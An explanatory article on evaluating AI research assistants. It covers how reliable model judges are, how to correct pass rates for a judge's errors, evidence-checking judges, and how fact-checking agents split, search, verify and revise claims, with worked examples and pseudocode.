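For many products, developers can manage by reading outputs and running simple checks. The guide on hamel.dev argues that many errors are plain bugs, which a developer can fix immediately without building an evaluation. A simple assertion, such as a line of code that rejects a report with no links, takes almost no effort. The guide recommends considering whether a failure is serious enough to justify a model judge before building one. Anthropic also says that teams can get surprisingly far at first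 with manual testing and intuition, and it developed early versions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from user feedback.

Computing power arguably matters more than evaluation. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan was writing about developing models, where testing an idea may require an expensive training run, while Ng was writing about products built on existing models. Of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews, 14 used models without further training, so they could try a new instruction at almost no cost but then had to find out whether it helped. The two views are compatible, and evaluation uses a growing amount of compute.

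Evaluation is the main bottleneck when outputs are long, only experts can grade them and the expected gains are small. It is less of a bottleneck for coding agents because compilers and tests give quick feedback. Pan and colleagues found that this feedback let teams improve coding agents faster. An insurance team in the same study learned about its agent's errors only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

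A research assistant is more like the insurance agent. Suppose 5 percent of the claims in its reports are false, and a fact-checking agent would remove a third of those errors, lowering the rate to 3.3 percent. A check for missing links would not detect the improvement, and someone reading a few reports probably wouldn't notice it either. To detect it reliably by comparing separate batches of reports, people would have to verify about 2,250 claims from each version, with and without the fact-checking agent.

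## Using models as judges, and correcting for their errors

A model judge could grade those 2,250 claims in an afternoon, but some of its verdicts would be wrong, and those errors would affect the score. A team can correct the score if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, but measuring that requires human grades.

### What a judge reads and returns

The simplest model judge takes an output x and supporting material C from the developers, and returns a verdict ŷ. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated judging, writes this as ŷ = J(x, C). For the research assistant, C might contain the user's request, a grading rule and perhaps a reference answer. This kind of judge cannot open a link or run a search. If C leaves out the cited pages, the judge's verdict on whether they support the report can only be a guess based on its training.

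Developers also choose the form of the verdict. With a rubric, the judge passes or fails the output on each of a list of criteria, or gives it points. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that scoring outputs one at a time can miss small differences, and that these scores shift more than pairwise results when developers replace the judge model. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of versions. Twenty versions of an assistant make 190 pairs, and the judge would have to compare each pair on every test request. Pairwise comparison also doesn't show whether either output is good enough to send to a customer.

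A finer grading scale may add little. On ELITR-Bench, a test of questions about meetings, GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. A comparison with human scores showed that its grades fell into only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10. A rise from 7 to 9 might therefore not reflect a better answer. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites this result as its reason for using a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

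### Measuring agreement with people

Teams test a judge by having people grade some of the same outputs and counting how often the verdicts match. In 2023, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human graders more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as two human graders matched each other.

Raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. If 90 percent of outputs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

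kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so if two graders agree 80 percent of the time and chance would give 50 percent, kappa is 0.6. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. Some judges moved by up to 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on a public test may do badly on a team's own reports. Bavaresco (2025) found similar variation, depending on the property being graded, the expertise of the human graders and whether a person or a model had written the text.

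Even high agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will rank systems correctly. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out that a judge with 85 percent agreement could make all its mistakes in one direction, putting a system's score 15 points too high or too low. If the errors went in opposite directions for two systems, the judge could rank them wrongly unless their true scores were more than 30 points apart. For systems only a few points apart, guaranteeing the correct order would require agreement above 99 percent.

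Rankings also change in practice, not just in the worst case. Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on a multiple-choice exam, using Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79 percent correct, as the answer key. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one. This grading penalises models for being better than the judge, because a model loses a point when it is right and the judge is wrong.

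### Position, length and self-preference

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. LechMazur (2026) gave judges two lightly edited versions of the same story, then repeated the comparison with the order swapped. The median judge changed its choice in 45 percent of decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66 percent. Some reversals are understandable because the versions were nearly the same, and a judge that picked at random would reverse its choice half the time, but a rate of 66 percent suggests a preference for one position. A team can reduce the problem by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the two verdicts agree, which doubles the number of judgments needed.

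Repeating the same comparison does not reveal a judge's position bias. Norman and colleagues found that two judges in commercial use had a severe position bias even though they were highly consistent when they repeated a comparison (reliability above 0.95).

Answer length now seems to influence judges less. Earlier judges often preferred longer answers, but Norman and colleagues measured only a very small effect in their 21 judges, using one set of instructions for comparing pairs. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. The preference for longer answers had weakened, but judges' preference for their own output was one of only three findings that had grown stronger.

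Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Selvam and Ghosh found almost no self-preference when judges could compare answers with the original passage, so the bias may be strongest when a judge has to assess quality without a source text to check against.

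### Correcting a pass rate

A judge can reject a good output or pass a bad one. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Suppose people and the judge grade the same 240 reports, and people find 200 good and 40 bad. The judge passed 180 of the good reports and rejected 28 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7.

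The judge's observed pass rate mixes good reports that it rightly passed with bad ones that it missed:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 90 percent of good reports, rejects 70 percent of bad ones, and passes 80 percent of a large batch overall, the true pass rate is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83 percent. In a batch of 1,000, about 833 reports are good and 167 are bad. The judge passes about 750 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones.

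Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The paper shows that, with the same error rates as above, the raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below 75 percent and too low when it is above. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluation pipelines instead treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or use informal fixes, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts.

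The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the true pass rate from 80 to 85 percent. The judge passes 78 percent of the old reports and 81 percent of the new ones, so a gain of 5 points looks like a gain of 3. The errors multiply every difference in pass rate by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. The team would need nearly three times as many test reports to distinguish the smaller difference from chance. The correction doesn't remove that need, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges the random variation along with the gain.

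### When the error rates differ between systems

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both systems. Suppose the new version is slightly worse, with a true pass rate of 78 percent instead of 80, but its bad reports are more convincing. The judge still passes 90 percent of the good reports, but now rejects only half of the bad ones. It therefore passes 81 percent of the new version's reports, compared with 78 percent of the old version's. Applying the old error rates to both gives corrected scores of 85 percent for the new version and 80 percent for the old one, which wrongly shows a 5-point improvement.

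A fact-checking agent could easily cause such a change. If it removes the obvious errors from the reports, a judge is more likely to miss those that remain.

The same failure occurs with real models. In a biology test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the judge could barely distinguish one model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but did much better with another model's. Several correction methods then ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In a mathematics test where two models nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias could produce a false winner. The paper recommends reporting a judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. If sensitivity + specificity − 1 clearly differs between two models, that is a strong warning against using the same error rates for both.

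Error rates from a different set of test cases can also mislead. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two model judges to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images for testing image recognition. Correcting the judges' results with their error rates on four other image sets gave estimates that between 37 and 58 percent of the labels were wrong. With error rates measured against the study's human labels, the estimate was 40 percent, close to the 36 percent that the human labels gave directly.

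### How many human grades a judge can save

The safest approach is for people to grade a random sample of each system's outputs. The team can then measure the judge's bias on that sample and adjust the judge's score for the full set. In the sample of 240 reports, people passed 200 and the judge passed 192, so the judge's pass rate was 3.3 percentage points lower. Adding 3.3 points to the judge's 80 percent also gives about 83 percent.

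Dorner and colleagues analysed a refinement called prediction-powered inference, which blends this estimate with the plain average of the human grades. The best blend gives the judge more weight when its verdicts closely follow the human grades.

For the 240 reports, the two corrections have quite different margins of error, even if the judge has graded thousands of further reports:

| Method | Approximate 95 percent margin |
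|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±5 points |
| Error-rate formula | ±7 points |
| Best blend of human and judge grades | ±4 points |

The formula does worse than ignoring the judge because it has to estimate two error rates from the sample and then divide by 0.6. But the team can reuse the error rates on later versions without paying for new human grades, as long as the rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prove that the formula still works if the later outputs contain a different mix of good and bad. They also suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad outputs, then using the results to decide which kind people should grade more of.

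The best blend of human and model grades makes 240 human grades about as informative as 350. That saves useful time, since each report takes two hours to grade, but it doesn't come close to replacing people, who still need 480 hours to grade the 240 reports.

Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 claims right and a judge grades 90 of them correctly. The judge then makes ten mistakes and the assistant makes five. However the judge's mistakes are distributed, it must reject more true claims than false ones, so a rejection is weak evidence of an error. In the comparison of two versions of the research assistant, such a judge could at best reduce the number of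 claims that people must verify per version from 2,250 to 1,125.

In tests on exam questions and chat answers, the saving was often much smaller than half. With simple right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the limit is a mathematical result and applies to newer ones too. A team can save more when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from a twofold to a fourfold saving. The proof assumes that people grade a random sample, and choosing the sample more cleverly might save slightly more.

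### Judging research proposals

Model judges do especially badly when a verdict depends on expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each question, four experienced researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and that reflected a score difference of at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

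Discussion and the confidence filter raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53 to 68 percent, and the final set reached 77 percent. The 77 percent figure is approximate because it combines scores from researchers who had not always read both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

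A judge that weak would be almost useless for measuring progress. If it were right 60 percent of the time on both good and bad proposals, a real 5-point gain would appear as a gain of only 1 point.

The test may underestimate both people and models. A LessWrong forum user commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. The models did somewhat better when the two proposals answered different questions, with Fable 5 scoring 69 percent on those pairs.

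A model can score low and still be good at research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight machine-learning problems and scored the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A program can measure the results of experiments, while *TASTE* compares models with the opinions of people who often disagree. Hand grading like Epoch's is still hard to replace for open-ended work whose results a program can't measure.

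### Judges that gather evidence

A judge can be more accurate if it checks the available records. Suppose a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the assistant replies that it has updated the report. A judge that reads only this reply cannot verify the claim. The evidence is in the saved report and in the trace, the log of everything the assistant did.

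Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a judge called Sauron that checks both. The savings task has 30 criteria, and a small model first groups those likely to need the same evidence. For each group, an investigator (a larger model with search tools) looks through the files and the trace in small pieces. In this example, it finds that the report gives total Amazon purchases as $1,147, while the account data in the trace gives $1,832.48.

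The investigator must cite a source for each finding instead of relying on its own summary, and a separate verifier retrieves that source. Code compares exact values. For findings that need interpretation, another model call reads only the finding and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning cannot influence it. The verifier returns rejected findings with a reason. A final step accepts a pass or fail only if the verified findings support it, and any criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as a fail. Fact-checkers search for evidence in a similar way, but they usually look in outside sources instead of an agent's own records.

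Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with other judges on 100 assistant tasks, for which people had graded 2,586 criteria. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real failures a judge caught with the share of its reported failures that were real. On separate tasks, they planted failures and counted how many each judge caught, and how often it flagged a matching version without the fault. All the judges ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

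| Judge | Evidence it could read | F1 | Cost of the 100 tasks | Planted failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Files and trace | 0.96 | $298 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Files | 0.92 | $388 | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | Changes to files | 0.92 | $2,058 | 58% | 50% |
| Autorubric | Final reply | 0.65 | $76 | 51% | 68% |

Many of the planted failures were visible only in the trace, so the comparison in the last two columns puts the other judges at a disadvantage. When Sanayei and colleagues gave Gandalf the full trace, it caught 74 percent of the failures with 7 percent false alarms. Autorubric caught 84 percent with 13 percent false alarms. Both still missed many cases in which the trace did not match the files, such as when an assistant tried to save a change but the change was not saved.

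Removing the trace lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, while removing the separate check of each finding lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading the right evidence, and a team on a tight budget might reasonably skip the separate check.

Real failures were harder to find than planted ones. On TRAIL, a set of 148 agent traces in which people had marked the errors, Sauron located 73 percent of the marked errors in general-assistant traces, compared with 55 percent for the best alternative. It identified both the location and the type of error in 44 percent of cases on general-assistant tasks, but in only 10 percent on coding tasks. It cost about twice as much as the other judges. The 100 assistant tasks all came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so Sauron's scores might be lower for agents that fail in other ways.

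Sauron's grades differed from the human grades on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 48 of these cases, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the human graders did, often failing an output over the criterion's literal wording or one small part of it. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed. Better searching would not settle the rest, because the people who write the criteria have to decide how strictly a judge should apply them.

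## How a fact-checking agent works, step by step

A fact-checking agent starts from ordinary text, so it has to work out what to check before it can check anything. Suppose a report has just compared San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge and Bay Bridge, and then returns to the first of them:

"This elegant bridge opened to traffic in 1933 and held the record for the longest suspension span until 1964."

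The sentence contains two factual claims, an opinion and a vague reference, "this bridge". The claim about the record is correct, but the year should be 1937, as in the earlier example.

### From a sentence to checkable claims

The checker first splits the sentence into short claims, because a sentence can be only partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. The example sentence splits into three claims: this bridge is elegant, this bridge opened to traffic in 1933, and this bridge held the record until 1964.

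A checker can split a sentence too finely or too coarsely. "This bridge held a record" is true of many bridges, so confirming it does little to verify the original sentence. Long claims are hard to check because the evidence may cover only part of them. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) examined 135 claims that its checker got wrong and listed this as one cause. Thirteen of the 135 were not claims at all, such as the bare name "Elvis Presley". *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead and marks a sentence wrong if any part of it is wrong. This method would flag the bridge sentence without showing which half needs correcting.

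Next, the checker rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. Given the claim and some surrounding text, it should return "The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in 1933." *VERISCORE* (2024) shows the model up to three sentences before the target and one after it, which isn't enough if the bridge's name appears further back. A wrong guess is worse than a missing name, because a checker that replaces "this bridge" with "the Bay Bridge", which opened in 1936, will change one wrong year to another and reject the true claim about the record.

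Some checkers stop when the context does not make a statement's meaning clear. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the model to return "Cannot be decontextualized", and *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) instructs its model to discard the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, which also checks for ambiguity that the context cannot resolve. Claimify was less likely than the other methods tested to leave out context that would change a verdict. Discarding an unclear sentence does little harm in an evaluation, but in a product the sentence would stay in the report unchecked, so the checker should flag it.

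The checker then chooses which claims to check. *VERISCORE* says that FActScore and SAFE, a 2024 checker, treat every claim as verifiable, even an opinion such as "the bridge is elegant". Such a checker might find a travel page that calls the bridge elegant and mark the opinion as a supported fact. *VERISCORE* skips opinions, advice and fiction. Other claims look factual but are still disputed, such as the origin of fortune cookies. Disputed claims accounted for 15 of the 135 errors that Xie and colleagues examined.

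### Searching and reading

For each remaining claim, the checker writes one or more search queries. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, used the claim itself as the query. A search for "Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in 1933" may favour pages that mention 1933, the year construction began, whereas "When did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" does not assume an answer. In a similar example from *EAVer*, a search about Einstein winning the Nobel Prize in 1922 can return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to misread.

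Models also tend to repeat themselves. Xie and colleagues saw models issue identical queries even when instructed to write new ones. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that chose its own searches, and 99 of the agent's 193 investigations of Wikipedia claims ended because it repeated an earlier action.

The search returns pages or snippets, and the checker picks out the passages that are relevant to the claim. A snippet may be enough to check an opening date, but it is often not enough to check a claim in a research report, because the evidence may be spread across a whole document.

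A fact-checking agent sometimes cannot open the best source. DiResta, who studies election rumours, built a bot that drafts corrections to posts on X and described the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). State and local government websites frequently blocked the bot, and it could not always read explanations that officials had posted on social media, so it often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) is instructed to treat a "page not found" message as insufficient evidence, which is right because failing to open a page does not show whether a claim is true.

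Recent and local events may have no record. DiResta notes that a bot can't find an explanation for a new rumour until someone who knows the circumstances has investigated it, and officials are busy on election day. Yao and colleagues generated news stories that contained errors and had GPT-4o check the claims from memory. GPT-4o failed to give a correct, well-reasoned verdict on 39 percent of claims from national stories and 80 percent of claims from local ones, mostly because it gave no verdict.

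The pages a checker can read may be wrong. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of a one-person website that became a key source for chatbots' answers about the US election. The person running it had no malicious intent, but the site's format suited language models, and some of its errors appeared in the chatbots' answers. Errors also spread when pages copy each other. If three travel sites took the date 1933 from the same blog, a checker that counted matching pages would find three confirmations from a single source.

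A list of approved websites would exclude some bad sources, but Chua objects that such lists favour established names and are hard to maintain as sites multiply. Chua proposes that an agent use a fixed procedure to check each site's age, staff, corrections policy and links to and from other sites. Propagandists would try to game this too, but people could read the record of each decision. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) sorts evidence into five levels: running code, academic papers, official documents, web pages and the model's own memory. The model assigns the levels itself, and the study uses them only to analyse results, so they do not stop the model from trusting a bad page.

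### Reaching a verdict

The judging step takes a claim and the passages found for it, and returns a verdict with a reason. A page from the bridge's operator that gives 1937 refutes the date. The claim about the record needs more evidence, because a page that calls the span the longest in 1937 does not show that nobody built a longer one before 1964. Sauron, the agent judge built by Sanayei and colleagues, has a rule for similar cases. The evidence must cover the whole set before Sauron passes a criterion containing "all", "every" or "none".

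When evidence is missing, models often give a verdict anyway. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o search results for 697 claims. The search returned nothing for 114 of them, but the model still judged 74 of these and got ten wrong. So few errors are weak evidence of skill, because about three quarters of all the claims were false and guessing "false" usually worked. In a report where most claims are true, the same habit would wrongly flag many true claims. Across all 697 claims, adding search reduced the share without a verdict from 45 to 16 percent but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7 to 13 percent. Irrelevant search results caused more than half of the wrong verdicts.

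A stricter test is to remove the relevant evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave their checkers only unrelated passages, and the checkers still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. The models may have remembered the correct answer for some of these claims, but the passages could not support the verdicts.

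Finding pages on the right subject can mislead a fact-checking agent more than finding nothing relevant. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues included 65 Wikipedia claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information". When the checker could search only a few dozen passages, most of them unrelated to these claims, it got 49 right. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject and got only 14 right. It declared 48 of the other 51 claims supported or refuted.

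The checker can also fail after finding the right passage. One claim in that study was that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge read a passage stating the opposite and correctly concluded that the claim was false, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported this verdict, a rule in the software changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. The same contradiction occurred in five claims, and code that took the verdict from the judge's assessment of each passage would have corrected all five.

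Such safety rules can do harm. Another rule required a second review whenever a claim seemed to report someone's words. It blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. The claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" also triggered a review, because "states" was misclassified as a verb.

A more limited rule requires a quotation for every verdict. In the other study by Pavlíček and colleagues, code confirms that each quotation appears in the passage cited. A separate model then judges what the quotation shows, without being told whether the first model offered it for or against the claim. The code can catch an invented quotation, but only the second model can catch a real one that the first model misinterpreted.

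### Changing the text

Finally, the system uses the verdicts and evidence to change the report. It keeps the statement about the record and rewrites the date, citing the page that gives 1937:

"This elegant bridge opened to traffic in 1937 and held the record for the longest suspension span until 1964."

If no reliable page gave an opening date, the system could delete that half of the sentence or send a precise question back to the research agent.

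A correction can leave related errors behind. If the next page says that the bridge held its record for 31 years, the writer probably subtracted 1933 from 1964, and the figure should now be 27. Rewriting can also introduce new mistakes, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* found research agents unreliable at revising their own reports. Replacing one year is therefore probably safer than asking a model to rewrite the page. Deleting claims can make a report less informative while improving its score on the measure that Min and colleagues use, which counts only the share of stated facts that are supported.

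### Pipelines, loops and trained checkers

Early checkers followed the same steps for every claim. FActScore splits a biography into claims, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each one and asks a model whether the claim is true. SAFE searches the web instead. For each relevant claim, it makes up to 13 calls to models and search engines: two to make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to reach a verdict. At that rate, a report with 200 claims could need 2,600 calls, many of them to check simple facts such as an opening date.

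At each step in FIRE, the model gives an answer if it is confident and otherwise writes another search query. The loop ends early if consecutive queries or results are nearly the same. If the model reaches the search limit, it must answer true or false from the evidence it has, so it cannot report that the evidence is insufficient. The model may answer without searching. Xie and colleagues tried requiring at least one search per claim, which nearly doubled the cost of searching without improving the verdicts. However, their test used many widely known facts, and the model's memory is less useful for recent or obscure ones.

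DeepFact-Eval, the checker built by Huang and colleagues, suits research reports better because it reads more. It uses the entire report as context, finds and summarises documents, and then returns to each document with follow-up questions about details the summary left out. If there is too little evidence and the budget allows, it searches again. Huang and colleagues found that snippet checkers tended to mark claims as unsupported when their searches failed, while general research agents accepted sources that were merely on the same topic. The follow-up questions address both problems, but they make each check slow and expensive.

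*EAVer* trains one model to manage the whole process. The model rates its confidence in each claim and also groups claims about the same subject. It runs one search for any group that contains a doubtful claim, writes a short note on what it found, and uses the note to judge the whole group. The two bridge claims would share a search, and a later claim about the bridge could reuse the note. However, one misleading page could affect every verdict in the group.

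The main saving comes from avoiding repeated work. On one set of texts, earlier checkers made between 36 and 104 searches per text, and 24 to 67 percent of the links they retrieved were repeats. *EAVer* made 3.4 searches per text, and 0.3 percent of its links were repeats. When the researchers removed the notes in a separate test, searches rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per text and repeats rose to 7.4 percent.

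The researchers also found that the model was strongly biased towards judging claims "supported". Without training or search, Qwen3-8B accepted about 89 percent of unsupported claims. They trained it on 1,447 demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.8, which could see the correct labels. With this training and access to search, it accepted 42 percent of unsupported claims on one benchmark and 36 percent on another. Further training on pairs of transcripts that differed only in their verdicts reduced the bias slightly further. Confidence did not reliably indicate when to search. Verdicts were right for 85 percent of high-confidence claims, 67 percent of medium-confidence claims and 80 percent of low-confidence claims. Medium-confidence claims often concerned familiar subjects, which led to broad searches, while obscure names led to precise ones.

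| Checker | When it searches | What it reads | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | For every claim | Wikipedia passages | Supported, not supported |
| SAFE | Up to five times per claim | Search snippets | Supported, not supported |
| FIRE | When unsure, up to a limit | Search snippets | True, false |
| DeepFact-Eval | Until the evidence is sufficient or the budget runs out | Document summaries and answers to follow-up questions | Supported, inconclusive, contradictory |
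| *EAVer* | Once per group containing a doubtful claim, up to eight times per text | Search results, condensed into notes | Supported, unsupported |

Extra searching does not reliably improve verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several methods that could search again. When the evidence was easy to find, the extra steps used two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy. When the checker had to search all of Wikipedia or large web archives, accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and none of the other methods recovered the loss. These tests used one small model, so a stronger one might search better.

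In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the passages that several systems had retrieved with evidence chosen by people, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. On a set of climate claims from social media, language models did worse with retrieved passages than with none. A team should therefore look at what its checker retrieves before paying for more searches.

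### A check-and-revise loop

The steps fit together in a short program. This version allows 40 searches per report, five per claim and three rounds of revision:

```
searches_left = 40
verdicts = {}

repeat up to 3 times:
    new_claims = claims in the report that are not in verdicts
    if new_claims is empty: stop

    for each claim in new_claims:
        evidence = []
        queries = []
        verdict = "unresolved"

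        while verdict is "unresolved"
              and length(queries) < 5
              and searches_left > 0:
            query = write_query(claim, evidence)
            if query is nearly the same as one in queries: break
            add query to queries
            add search_and_read(query) to evidence
            searches_left = searches_left - 1
            if evidence is not empty:
                verdict = judge(claim, evidence)

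        verdicts[claim] = verdict
        if verdict is "refuted":
            report = rewrite(report, claim, evidence)

flag every claim in the report without a "supported" verdict
send flagged claims to the research agent or a person
```

In the first round, the program replaces 1933 with 1937. The new date counts as a new claim, so the program checks it in the second round. In the third, it finds no new claims and stops. If the program changes a sentence in the last round, it flags the sentence because the new version is unchecked.

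The program does not call the judge when the evidence list is empty, so the model can't guess after a failed search. A claim stays unresolved if its searches run out. Sanayei and colleagues similarly attach an evidence-missing marker to criteria that fail only because the budget ran out. Eight difficult claims could use up all 40 of the program's searches, so it should check the most important claims first.

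### Where the checker sits

A system that writes research reports usually makes a plan, gathers sources, writes each section and assembles the report. A checker can run after any of these stages, but it can catch only the errors that exist by then. Huang and colleagues sort errors in research reports into failures of collection, such as inventing references; failures of analysis, such as reversing cause and effect; and failures of generalisation, such as dropping a qualification.

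After planning, the agent has little text to check, but the plan may rest on a false assumption. If it includes a section on why the bridge opened in 1933, at the depth of the Depression, one search for the opening date can prevent several pages of mistaken explanation. This check takes little effort, but it cannot catch errors introduced during research or writing.

After research, the checker can compare the notes with their sources. It can find dead links, invented references and pages that copied each other while the research agent can still look for replacements. But if the notes correctly give 1937 as the opening date and the writing agent reports it as the start of construction, this check can't catch the error because it happens before the writing.

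A check after each section would catch that mistake before later sections repeat it. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a generated biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. They suggest that early errors lead to later ones, though biographies also tend to begin with widely known facts such as nationality, which models get right more often. A section-by-section checker cannot find contradictions with sections not yet written, and it may repeat searches unless it reuses evidence from earlier sections. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) also checks one segment at a time, but on finished reports. Its agent sees both the segment and the original research task.

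At the end, the checker can compare the corrected opening date with the 31-year record on another page and catch errors introduced during final editing. Repairs are harder by then. If a whole section explains why the bridge opened in 1933, changing the year leaves an explanation of something that never happened, so the system has to research and write the section again. Even so, a team that can run only one check should probably run it at the end, because any earlier check would miss errors that later stages add.

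## How fact-checking agents are tested

Before adding a checker to its pipeline, a team needs to know the checker's detection rate and false-alarm rate. The standard test runs the checker on hand-labelled claims and compares its verdicts with the labels.

Suppose the set contains 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and the checker flags 14 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones. Its detection rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, and its false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent.

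### Converting precision and recall

Research papers usually report precision and recall instead, often for the claims that a checker accepts as supported. Precision is then the share of accepted claims that really are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts. The checker in the example accepts 72 true claims and 6 false ones, so its precision is 72 out of 78, or 92 percent, and its recall is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent. Someone who saw only these two figures might not realise that the checker missed 6 of the 20 errors.

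To convert the figures, a reader also needs s, the share of claims in the test that are supported:

false-alarm rate = 1 − recall

detection rate = 1 − recall × (1 − precision) / precision × s / (1 − s)

In the example, s is 0.8, and the formulas give 10 and 70 percent again. If a paper doesn't state s but does give accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right), the reader can work it out:

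s = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall / precision − 2 × recall)

Some tests report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of supported claims that the checker accepts. This prevents a checker from scoring well just because most claims are supported. In one set of news summaries, 501 of 558 claims are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would score 90 percent on accuracy but 50 percent on balanced accuracy.

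Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can still make quite different errors. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker that their company sells, which combines the verdicts of three models. They also tested each model alone on the same sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 80.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
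| Reader C alone | 79.6% | 79.5% | 20.3% |
| Reader A alone | 78.7% | 67.8% | 10.5% |

If these rates held in a report with 270 true claims and 30 false ones, GauntletScore would catch 23 false claims and wrongly flag 47 true ones. Reader A would catch 20 and wrongly flag 28. A team with little time to review flags might reasonably prefer Reader A, although it has the lowest score.

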